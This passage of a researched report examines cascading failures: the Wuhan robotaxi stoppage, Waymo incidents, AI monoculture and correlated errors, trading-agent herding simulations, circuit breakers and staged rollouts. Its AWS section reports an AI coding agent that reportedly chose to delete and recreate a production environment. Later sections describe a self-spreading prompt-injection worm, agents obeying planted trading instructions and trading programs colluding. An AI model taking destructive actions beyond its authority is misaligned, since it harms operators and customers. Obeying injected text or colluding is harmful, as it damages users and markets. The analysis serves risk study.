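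Some of the cars stopped on elevated roads in fast traffic. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, described a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but didn't think it was safe to get out. After about half an hour, he received an automatic message in the car giving a "network issue" as the cause. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

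Police called it a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had a driving software failure. A Chinese commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as fact. It adds that the cars stopped where they were because losing the connection triggered their "minimal risk strategy", a preset response for when a car can't continue safely.

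This would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it is not an official finding. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that by early September Baidu had still not published the cause or what it had fixed, although the service had returned to some outer districts in August.

If Zhu is right, an ordinary communications failure stopped the cars, and the driving model made no bad judgment. Stopping is often sensible for one car with a fault, but it becomes a hazard when a hundred cars do it at once on main roads at night, much as the wind turbines' protective settings did in South Australia.

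Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over. Chinese officials seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to the same commentary, a draft national standard completed in June would require a driverless car to cope by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

The stoppage also led China to stop issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's rivals therefore couldn't add cars or expand to new cities, even if their own fleets were working normally.

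### Fireworks and floods

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its cars kept getting into situations they had no prepared response for. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, as The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes, but nobody was hurt.

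Waymo blamed the congestion, which stopped ordinary drivers too. A human driver with a low battery might have left earlier or parked, so the company's planning was probably part of the problem. One Waymo also drove over a lit firework and caught fire. That looks more like a mistake by the driving software, but it didn't spread to other cars.

Waymo did better in a storm on 18 November. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet beforehand, and paused service in the San Francisco area at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* mentions only two disabled or stranded cars, one of them blocking traffic at a flooded intersection. This is weak evidence that Waymo can now prevent a large stoppage, since a storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

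### The same truck twice

An older and much smaller incident is better evidence that identical models can make identical mistakes. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and sat at an angle to the road. A Waymo hit the pickup after wrongly predicting its path, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup.

Waymo described both collisions when it recalled its software in February 2024. They were minor, and the first did not cause the second. But the model's prediction was wrong, and because both cars ran the same software, the second was likely to repeat the first one's error. Two human drivers could also have misjudged such an odd sight, but they would have been less likely to make the same mistake. The shared software also let Waymo correct the fault in the whole fleet with an update.

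### Did an AI agent delete part of Amazon's cloud?

Early in 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable".

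Amazon rejected much of this. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access permissions, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The company also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

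The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved, but it called this a coincidence, according to Gizmodo. The Stack quotes the company as saying an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Both accounts describe a limited failure in a service that few people need urgently, so it was much less serious than the AWS outage of October 2025.

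Even if true, Amazon's explanation is incomplete. The agent's permissions explain how it could delete something important, but not why it did. Gizmodo made a similar point, that a person could have made the same mistake but in this case didn't. The fault could lie in the agent's choice, the engineer's instructions or both. In each case, tighter permissions could have prevented the damage.

Deciding between these would require a record of what the engineer asked for, what the agent proposed and whether anybody approved it. AWS wrote an internal report but never published it, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells. Its employees may have had reasons to complain, because managers had set a goal for 80% of them to use the tool every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour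 AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon now requires another person to review access to production systems, the ones that customers depend on. This change is easier to interpret than Amazon's denial. It suggests that the earlier controls were too weak for at least some of the people or programs using them. This may be the best-documented case of an AI agent disrupting a cloud service, but it shows only that an agent with too much access probably carried out a destructive change, and that the damage stayed within one service.

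### Bad advice can look like human error

The lack of an AI-caused cascade is meaningful evidence because investigators have studied several large failures closely. They found causes other than a model's decision in the CrowdStrike crash, the Iberian blackout and the Cloudflare outage, although the last involved a file for a machine-learning model.

The evidence would be stronger if AI had been running much of this equipment for years. Where a model only advises, a person or another program has to act before anything happens, which gives somebody a chance to catch a mistake but can also hide the model's part in a failure. If an operator schedules too little reserve because a model's forecast was wrong, an investigation could easily record a planning error. CISA's guidance warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and that the reasons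 for a model's output can be hard to reconstruct.

Companies also control much of the evidence. Investigators published hundreds of pages on the Iberian blackout, but Baidu had published no explanation five months after its cars stopped in Wuhan.

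## Would many AI agents acting at once make such failures likelier?

Two Waymos running the same software hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Millions of people now have AI agents, many of which run on the same few models, so one mistake could happen in many places at once. Agents can also react to each other, as trading programs did in the flash crash. In simulated markets, a few hundred agents can turn one false headline into a crash, but agents with good information make prices steadier. There is very little evidence from live markets yet.

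### Ten million accounts

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that act through their users' accounts. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) describes how both can access people's emails, logins and calendars. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in about six weeks, CNA reported.

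OpenAI introduced its always-on Dots agents in late September. They all ran on one model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, but each had its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Separate computers help stop a crash on one from spreading to others, but they don't protect against a fault in the shared model. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to a cheaper subscription tier, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

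Large numbers of agents become dangerous when many of them respond to the same thing, such as a rumour about a bank or a sudden drop in the price of electricity. Ten million agents booking different dinners have no combined effect. But if enough home car chargers start together, the harm to the power grid is the same whether a hacker started them or agents did so to save money.

Agents already trade shares. Wang and Saxena note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

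### The same wrong answers

Computer scientists call wide reliance on one algorithm a monoculture, after farms where all the plants are alike and one disease can destroy the whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The theorem assumes, roughly, that a second independent opinion is worth having and that a firm does better when its rival is less accurate. Then, however accurate the staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever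 the other does. When both firms use it, they hire worse employees on average than if both had relied on their staff.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The two people hired are worth 2.48 in total on average if both firms rely on their staff, and 2.47 if both use the algorithm. Yet a firm that went back to its staff while the other kept the algorithm would get 1.23 on average instead of 1.24.

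The difference arises when the first firm passes over the best candidate by mistake. A second firm with its own list has a good chance of noticing that person, while one with the same list takes whoever comes next on it.

The loss in this example is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates a limit on the losses in one kind of hiring market, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. A monoculture may therefore do little harm under ordinary conditions. For infrastructure, the bigger worry is the unusual case in which the shared algorithm is badly wrong and no independent judgment is available.

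Choosing models from different companies may not restore much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. It looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will naturally agree on right answers.

On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

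Some of this agreement is probably harmless. One wrong answer can be much more tempting than the others, so people might choose it too. A mistake in the answer key would also cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. Suppose 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

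Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading. They gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market and averaged five answers to each. Then they removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared the rest. If the remaining parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

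variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured σ² as 0.021 and ρσ² as 0.010, so the average of a million such agents would vary about as much as the average of two independent ones.

More capable models behaved more alike here too, but sharing a provider made no clear difference. Seven models are too few to say much about providers, and Kim and colleagues, who tested far more models, did find a difference. Some of the correlation may also come from sensible shared reactions, for instance to analysts' opinions, rather than from shared errors.

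### Agents that influence each other

Agents can also cause cascades, because one agent's actions can affect the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and discusses what makes failure more likely, including networks that let faults spread and feedback between agents. The report is more useful as a list of risks to look for than as evidence of how often failures will happen.

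*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, groups of language models settled on shared conventions without anyone coordinating them. In the other, researchers rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. People learned to do so, but language models' choices stayed about as similar as before. That would be a disadvantage in a crash, when a seller does best by not selling at the same time as everyone else.

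*When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market, and its results are more reassuring. On the first day, the agents made extremely similar choices about whom to hire, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules. Prices, capacities and ratings all responded to what the agents did. For example, a popular carrier may fill up or charge more, which gives the next agent a reason to hire another.

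Agents can also pass on instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text such as an email, and an agent that reads the text follows them. If they include an order to send the text to others, the attack becomes a worm. When ten agents read each copy and each has a chance p of obeying, the average number of new victims per victim is

R = 10p

The worm can therefore keep growing if p is above 10%. Wang and Saxena calculated from published test results that p would be above 10% for even the most resistant advanced model in one set of tests. In experiments, researchers have made such texts spread through email assistants. A real outbreak would also require agents that can write to many others without approval, and companies would presumably try to filter the text once they noticed it.

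Agents built on language models are still slow by market standards. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, the most popular of the 15 academic designs they examined, took more than four minutes to make one decision. A high-frequency trading program needs less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But the steepest part of the flash crash lasted about as long as one TradingAgents decision, so several hundred agents that start together could finish selling before anyone understands why.

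### What regulators are worried about

Financial regulators worry most about herding, in which many traders buy or sell together because they copy each other or respond alike to the same news. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, as Constantin reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). According to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out whether AI agents herd.

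In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee added that agents might collude or threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research in which trading programs colluded without any agreement or instruction to cooperate. The programs, which learned by trial and error, kept their profits high by under-reacting to new information, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

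The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), also from November, warns that AI is connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. But it notes that recent volatility spread little between markets and that the British financial system stayed resilient.

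The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, monitors risks that cross borders. In October it asked firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must get human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). But its chair, Andrew Bailey, called the cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern", as Martin reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026), and asked firms to prepare for disruption at many firms at once or in technology they share.

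In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but perhaps more fragile under stress. It also noted that some AI-driven funds had traded more heavily than usual in the turmoil of March 2020. This is one of the few pieces of evidence from real markets, but heavy trading by some funds doesn't prove that they herded.

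### A false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested the worry directly. They first had three language models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, decide whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Each model saw each of 108 market descriptions three times. The descriptions gave the stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and half included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. Wang and Saxena also tried four hoaxes that had moved real markets, slightly altering some. The table gives the proportion of decisions that were to sell.

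| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting investigation (invented for the test) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |

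A model that sold on the invented headline nearly always sold everything it had.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour's trading in one share, with up to 800 agents that followed these measured probabilities. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and the agents' decisions were staggered. The share's true value was $100, and other traders bought it when the price fell below that. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times. With DeepSeek's decisions, the invented headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were similar.

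The number of shares mattered less than how quickly the agents sold them. Suppose that N agents hold the share, a fraction q of them sell, each sells h shares, and the sales take T seconds:

shares sold per second = N × q × h / T

In the simulation, other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100. Steady selling therefore lowers the price by roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. One large seller without agents sold 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. If 400 agents all sell on the headline and 14 out of 15 see it, they sell only 112,000 shares, but they do it in four minutes:

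400 × 14/15 × 300 / 240 = 467 a second

This should lower the price by about $5.80. The average fall in the simulation was larger, at 9.6%, partly because each sale moved the price further once the market became volatile.

Agents could also make a fall worse without any false report. A crash like the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2% with no agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. The DeepSeek agents tended to sell after large falls when their positions were already losing money, so each round of sales could set off more. When 400 of these agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell 35.9%. Luna's agents did not trade on price changes alone and added nothing to the fall.

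### Steadier prices and occasional bubbles

Ross and colleagues found that agents could also make a market work better. In their simulation, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed this value more closely. With only agents trading, the average error was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

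Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments each round, all asserting that the figure was 25 to 30% too high. The error now rose with the number of agents, reaching five to seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. However, the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether the agents would obey bad instructions. The random traders did better because they didn't read the comments.

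Other simulations have produced mixed results on how stable such markets are. In the 20-round markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), the average price rose above the asset's true value and then fell back. But the results varied by model. Llama 3.1 70B produced bubbles, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, kept prices near the true value. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), markets that used a single advanced model followed true values, but a market that mixed Gemini-3-Flash with five agents running the smaller Qwen3-14B was more volatile. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices settled less well than in markets with human traders. Updating a model could apparently create or remove a bubble, so general claims about how AI agents trade are hard to defend.

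None of these experiments can show how likely a real crash is. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats simulations as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right. Wang and Saxena's market has one share with a fixed value and no other exchanges, and its agents can't look anything up before they sell. The market is also about as deep as that for a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash every time. That is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to own the same share and make decisions as if they ran on the same model.

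### Can caution and variety prevent a herd?

A simple trading program follows its rule however strange the news is, but a language model can detect when something looks wrong, as Luna did in Wang and Saxena's test. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about two hoaxes, the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those it noted that the news needed confirmation. A simulated market of Luna agents didn't react to either hoax, although the tweet disrupted the real market in 2013.

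This caution was unreliable, though. Luna sold every time on the Emulex press release, which looked like official company news. People had believed it too, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes. Gemini's caution about the Associated Press tweet came partly from memory of the 2013 hack, which wouldn't help against a new hoax. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and many of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the news a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

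Different instructions might also make agents behave differently. Wang and Saxena gave the agents five personas, such as a cautious retiree, a day trader and a saver who rarely sells. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 4% of runs, down from about 92%. With 400 agents, it still caused one in every run. The personas also created a new problem, because momentum traders sell when prices fall. Without personas, Luna's agents had not worsened the 2010-style crash, but 400 of them with personas deepened it from 9.2% to 12.7%.

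Mixing the three models did less to prevent a crash. The headline still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents, because agents running all three models usually sold in response to it. Mixing did help when something else started the fall, since Luna's agents didn't join the selling.

Varying the timing helped more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs rather than every run, but 600 still did so in 97%. Varied timing therefore raised the number of agents needed to make a crash likely, which could be enough protection if the number of agents in real systems is low.

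Adding more agents that run on the same model does not provide this kind of protection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the added agents make an attack more worthwhile, because a trick that works on one works on all of them.

### Can AI repair flaws first?

The most hopeful argument is that AI could find and repair shared flaws before they cause a failure. There is good evidence that it can do the technical part. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automatic systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them. By September 2026, Martin was citing an observable increase in software patches.

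However, a patch protects only the systems it is installed on, as Slammer's victims found. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that organisations that can't keep up with the faster pace of patching face greater operational risks. Faster patching also leaves less time for testing, and any update sent to every customer at once could contain a mistake like CrowdStrike's.

Attackers can use the same tools, and Martin reports that security agencies think AI could make flaws faster and cheaper to exploit as well as to find. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends a lot on who has to install the repair. A cloud company may be able to update its servers within hours, while the owner of an old security camera may never update it. Fixing security flaws also wouldn't stop herding, because an agent without any can still sell everything after reading a false headline.

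On this evidence, many agents acting at once would probably make sudden failures more likely in thinly traded markets, especially after convincing false news. The evidence is much weaker for large markets, where real agents may hold different assets and act at different times. There is hardly any evidence for physical infrastructure.

### What would settle the question

The four quantities in the selling formula can all be measured in a real market. Brokers know how many shares their customers own and when each order arrives, so they could calculate N, h and T if they recorded which accounts use an agent and which model it runs on. The fraction that sells, q, is harder to measure because it can change with every new model and every piece of news. Researchers could repeat Wang and Saxena's test on each new model, then compare the results with what agents did after a real hoax.

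Researchers would also need to compare agents with people who have similar accounts at the same broker, because people herd too. If agents sold no more often than people after the same news, and no closer together in time, there would be much less reason to worry about them. The comparison should include days when prices fall sharply, because agents that seem independent on calm days could still all sell in a crash.

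No broker can see the whole market, and firms have good reasons not to share their customers' trades. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) proposes an index of how fragile a market becomes when millions of customers take advice from agents running on the same few models, and a way to measure it that protects privacy. Grid operators would need similar figures for the chargers and batteries that each model controls, and for how close together in time they switch on. These may be hard to get, since operators in Spain couldn't even monitor most small solar systems.

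## What stops a fast failure, and does it work at machine speed?

Better data on AI agents would show how likely they are to act together, but it wouldn't stop them once they started. In Spain, operators had 27 seconds between the first large disconnection and the loss of the last link to France. The steepest part of the flash crash lasted about four and a half minutes. Some safeguards work that quickly, mostly because they follow a simple rule without anyone having to diagnose the problem first. That simplicity can also make them harmful in situations their designers didn't expect.

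### Pausing a single share

After the flash crash, American regulators approved price limits for individual shares, called "limit up-limit down". *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the rules. For most of the day, shares in the largest companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below a reference price, which is roughly the share's average price over the last five minutes. If the best bid stays at the upper limit, or the best offer at the lower one, for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for at least five minutes.

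The price limit takes effect instantly and would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture. The trading pause is slower and gives buyers time to appear.

The system had a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when American markets opened after heavy selling in Asia. ICI, the trade body for American investment funds, counted more than 1,300 halts, some within a minute of trading opening or reopening. The SEC counted 1,278, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's, did particularly badly. Trading paused at least once in 302 of the 1,569 ETFs.

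An ETF should cost about as much as the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs buy it when it gets too cheap. But other safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the underlying securities from trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange. Without those prices, it was hard to know what a fund was worth, so the safeguards made ETF prices less stable, and many funds fell steeply.

Many halts also came at the wrong moment. About 60% stopped securities that were already rising from their lows, according to *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015).

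The markets later changed how they set the first reference price for a security that hadn't traded in its opening auction. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75% after the change, which suggests that a poor starting price had caused many of them.

Even a well-timed pause has limited effects. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, found that pauses on American exchanges tended to break price trends and helped traders work out a sensible price, but did not calm the market.

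### Do halts make people rush to sell?

A trader who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders sell early, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is China's experience in January 2016. Under its new circuit breaker, a 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a move of more than 7% ended trading for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. The regulator suspended it that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

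The two triggers were so close together that after the first halt, a small further fall would leave everyone unable to trade until the next day. American exchanges had made much the same mistake 18 years earlier, on 27 October 1997, when they stopped trading for half an hour after a fall of about 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 prices had fallen to the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) says that people afterwards thought the low, closely spaced triggers might have added to the selling.

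*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a mathematical model. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell beforehand and the price has to fall until others will take the risk. The paper also examines trading in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market approached a trigger, and it rose faster the closer the market came. This fits the model, but markets mostly get close to a trigger on days with terrible news, when volatility would be high anyway. Chen recommends setting wider triggers in markets that normally swing more, such as China's (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

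The American market has halted four times since the flash crash, all in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread, and all at the current first trigger, a 7% fall. The Working Group, which consisted of exchanges and advisers from trading and investment firms, found no magnet effect. It pointed out that prices kept falling past 7% after trading resumed but never reached the next trigger at 13%. That is a weak test, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, has better evidence, though its members run the halts. It looked at trading just before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back.

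*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same days. Volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen furthest. On balance, a short halt after a large fall seems to do little harm, but a tight trigger that threatens to close the market for the day can do a lot of harm.

Part of the American system was slower than the machines it was meant to restrain. On 16 March 2020, the index reached the trigger for a halt one second after the market opened. Software halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but the futures exchange halted trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. The manual halt took about a minute on each of the four occasions it was used, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during those delays.

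A halt also does not repair whatever is causing the trouble. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates faulty orders that arrive only for a fixed period. That period keeps running during the halt, so some of the danger passes while nobody can trade. Knight Capital's eighth server had no such time limit and would have kept sending faulty orders when trading resumed.

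### A few machines first

A staged rollout limits how many machines a bad update can reach before a person or program notices the problem. The company first installs the update on its own machines, then on a small test group of customers' machines, and then on larger groups. Monitoring software compares crashes and errors with their usual levels. If crashes or errors rise too far, the software stops the release and restores the previous version.

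Suppose a company has 8.5 million machines, the number that CrowdStrike's file crashed, and releases an update in four stages:

| Share of machines updated | Machines updated | Crashes if the fault affects 1 machine in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,500 | About 1 |
| 1% | 85,000 | About 9 |
| 10% | 850,000 | 85 |
| 100% | 8,500,000 | 850 |

If a fault crashed every machine, this release would stop after 8,500 crashes, a thousandth of the real number. A rare fault could easily pass the first stage. If a fault affects a share p of machines, the chance that a test group of n machines has no crashes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so for a fault that affects 1 machine in 10,000, a test group needs about 30,000 machines to have a 95% chance of at least one crash. A single crash may not be enough to reveal the fault, because computers also crash for other reasons.

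Some faults don't show up at any stage of a gradual release. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's software had no effect for almost five months, so testing the February version on a few machines first would not have revealed it. Releasing the July file in stages probably would have, and CrowdStrike now releases such files that way too.

The drawback is that waiting an hour after each of the first three stages would delay the update by three hours for most machines. That would hardly have mattered with Slammer, because the fix had been available for months, but three hours can matter when criminals are already using a flaw.

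On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare ran into this problem while hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare says it introduced the main change gradually, but its engineers also switched off an internal testing tool through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. This exposed an old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Less than three weeks earlier, the company's oversized file had shown the danger of sending a change everywhere at once.

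After the CrowdStrike crash, Microsoft announced that other companies must release updates to their Windows security software gradually, with monitoring at each stage. The companies must also test how they would respond to an incident, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. Since April 2025, antivirus makers have had to meet new requirements to keep the right to sign their Windows drivers, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025). Windows normally won't load an unsigned driver, so they have a strong incentive to comply.

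Automatic reversal is no use if the computer can't start. In August 2025, Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery, which lets the company send repairs to computers stuck in Windows' recovery mode. This could have avoided much of the manual work in 2024. But it is also another way to change many computers quickly, so the repairs need testing in stages as well.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

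Another way to limit the damage from a faulty update is to restrict where its code runs. CrowdStrike's error would probably not have crashed whole computers if the code had run in user mode, like ordinary programs, instead of in the Windows kernel.

Microsoft has worked for more than two years to let security products do more of their work there. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), the new platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It reports activity such as file changes and new processes to security products, and lets them block it. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon should follow in the first quarter of 2027, and the other five products by mid-2027.

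Cimpanu (2026) points out in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that the change is only partial. A CrowdStrike executive described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have, which suggests that part of Falcon will stay in the kernel. Microsoft also says it will continue to support other companies' kernel drivers.

There are good reasons to keep some security software in the kernel. CIO Dive interviewed specialists in March 2026, before Microsoft released its platform. One said that a kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it acts, whereas software in user mode detects it only afterwards and may be too slow. Microsoft's platform can block events, which should help with this. Another said that malware is as likely to disable a security product in user mode as the product is to stop the malware. User mode is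 also slower, and customers with sluggish computers may turn off some of the protection. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected some software to stay in the kernel and some to move, which is roughly what is happening.

### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Load shedding in power grids is the clearest example of a safeguard that works at machine speed. When supply falls short and the frequency drops, relays cut off blocks of customers until supply and demand match again.

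A rough calculation shows why this can't wait for a person. Let f₀ be the normal frequency and ΔP the shortage as a share of the generators' capacity. Let H be the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could replace their full output. Then, at first,

rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

With f₀ = 50 Hz, a 10% shortage and H = 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. In continental Europe, automatic load shedding starts at 49 Hz and would cut off almost half of all demand by the time the frequency fell to 48 Hz.

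Automatic load shedding had its largest European test on 4 November 2006. A German grid operator switched off a power line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass underneath, and the resulting overloads split the continental grid into three. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW. Relays there cut off about 17,000 MW of demand, and more than 15 million households lost power. The cuts exceeded the original shortage because many small generators had also disconnected as the frequency fell, according to the grid operators' final report. Operators rejoined the three parts within 38 minutes. In the April 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal were without power for up to 16 hours because their emergency system was designed for a different problem.

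Load shedding is crude because a relay that cuts off a district usually can't exempt the customers who need power most. Newcastle Airport, for example, lost supply in Britain's 2019 power cut. Disconnecting a district also disconnects its rooftop solar panels, so on a sunny day the grid gains less than engineers planned.

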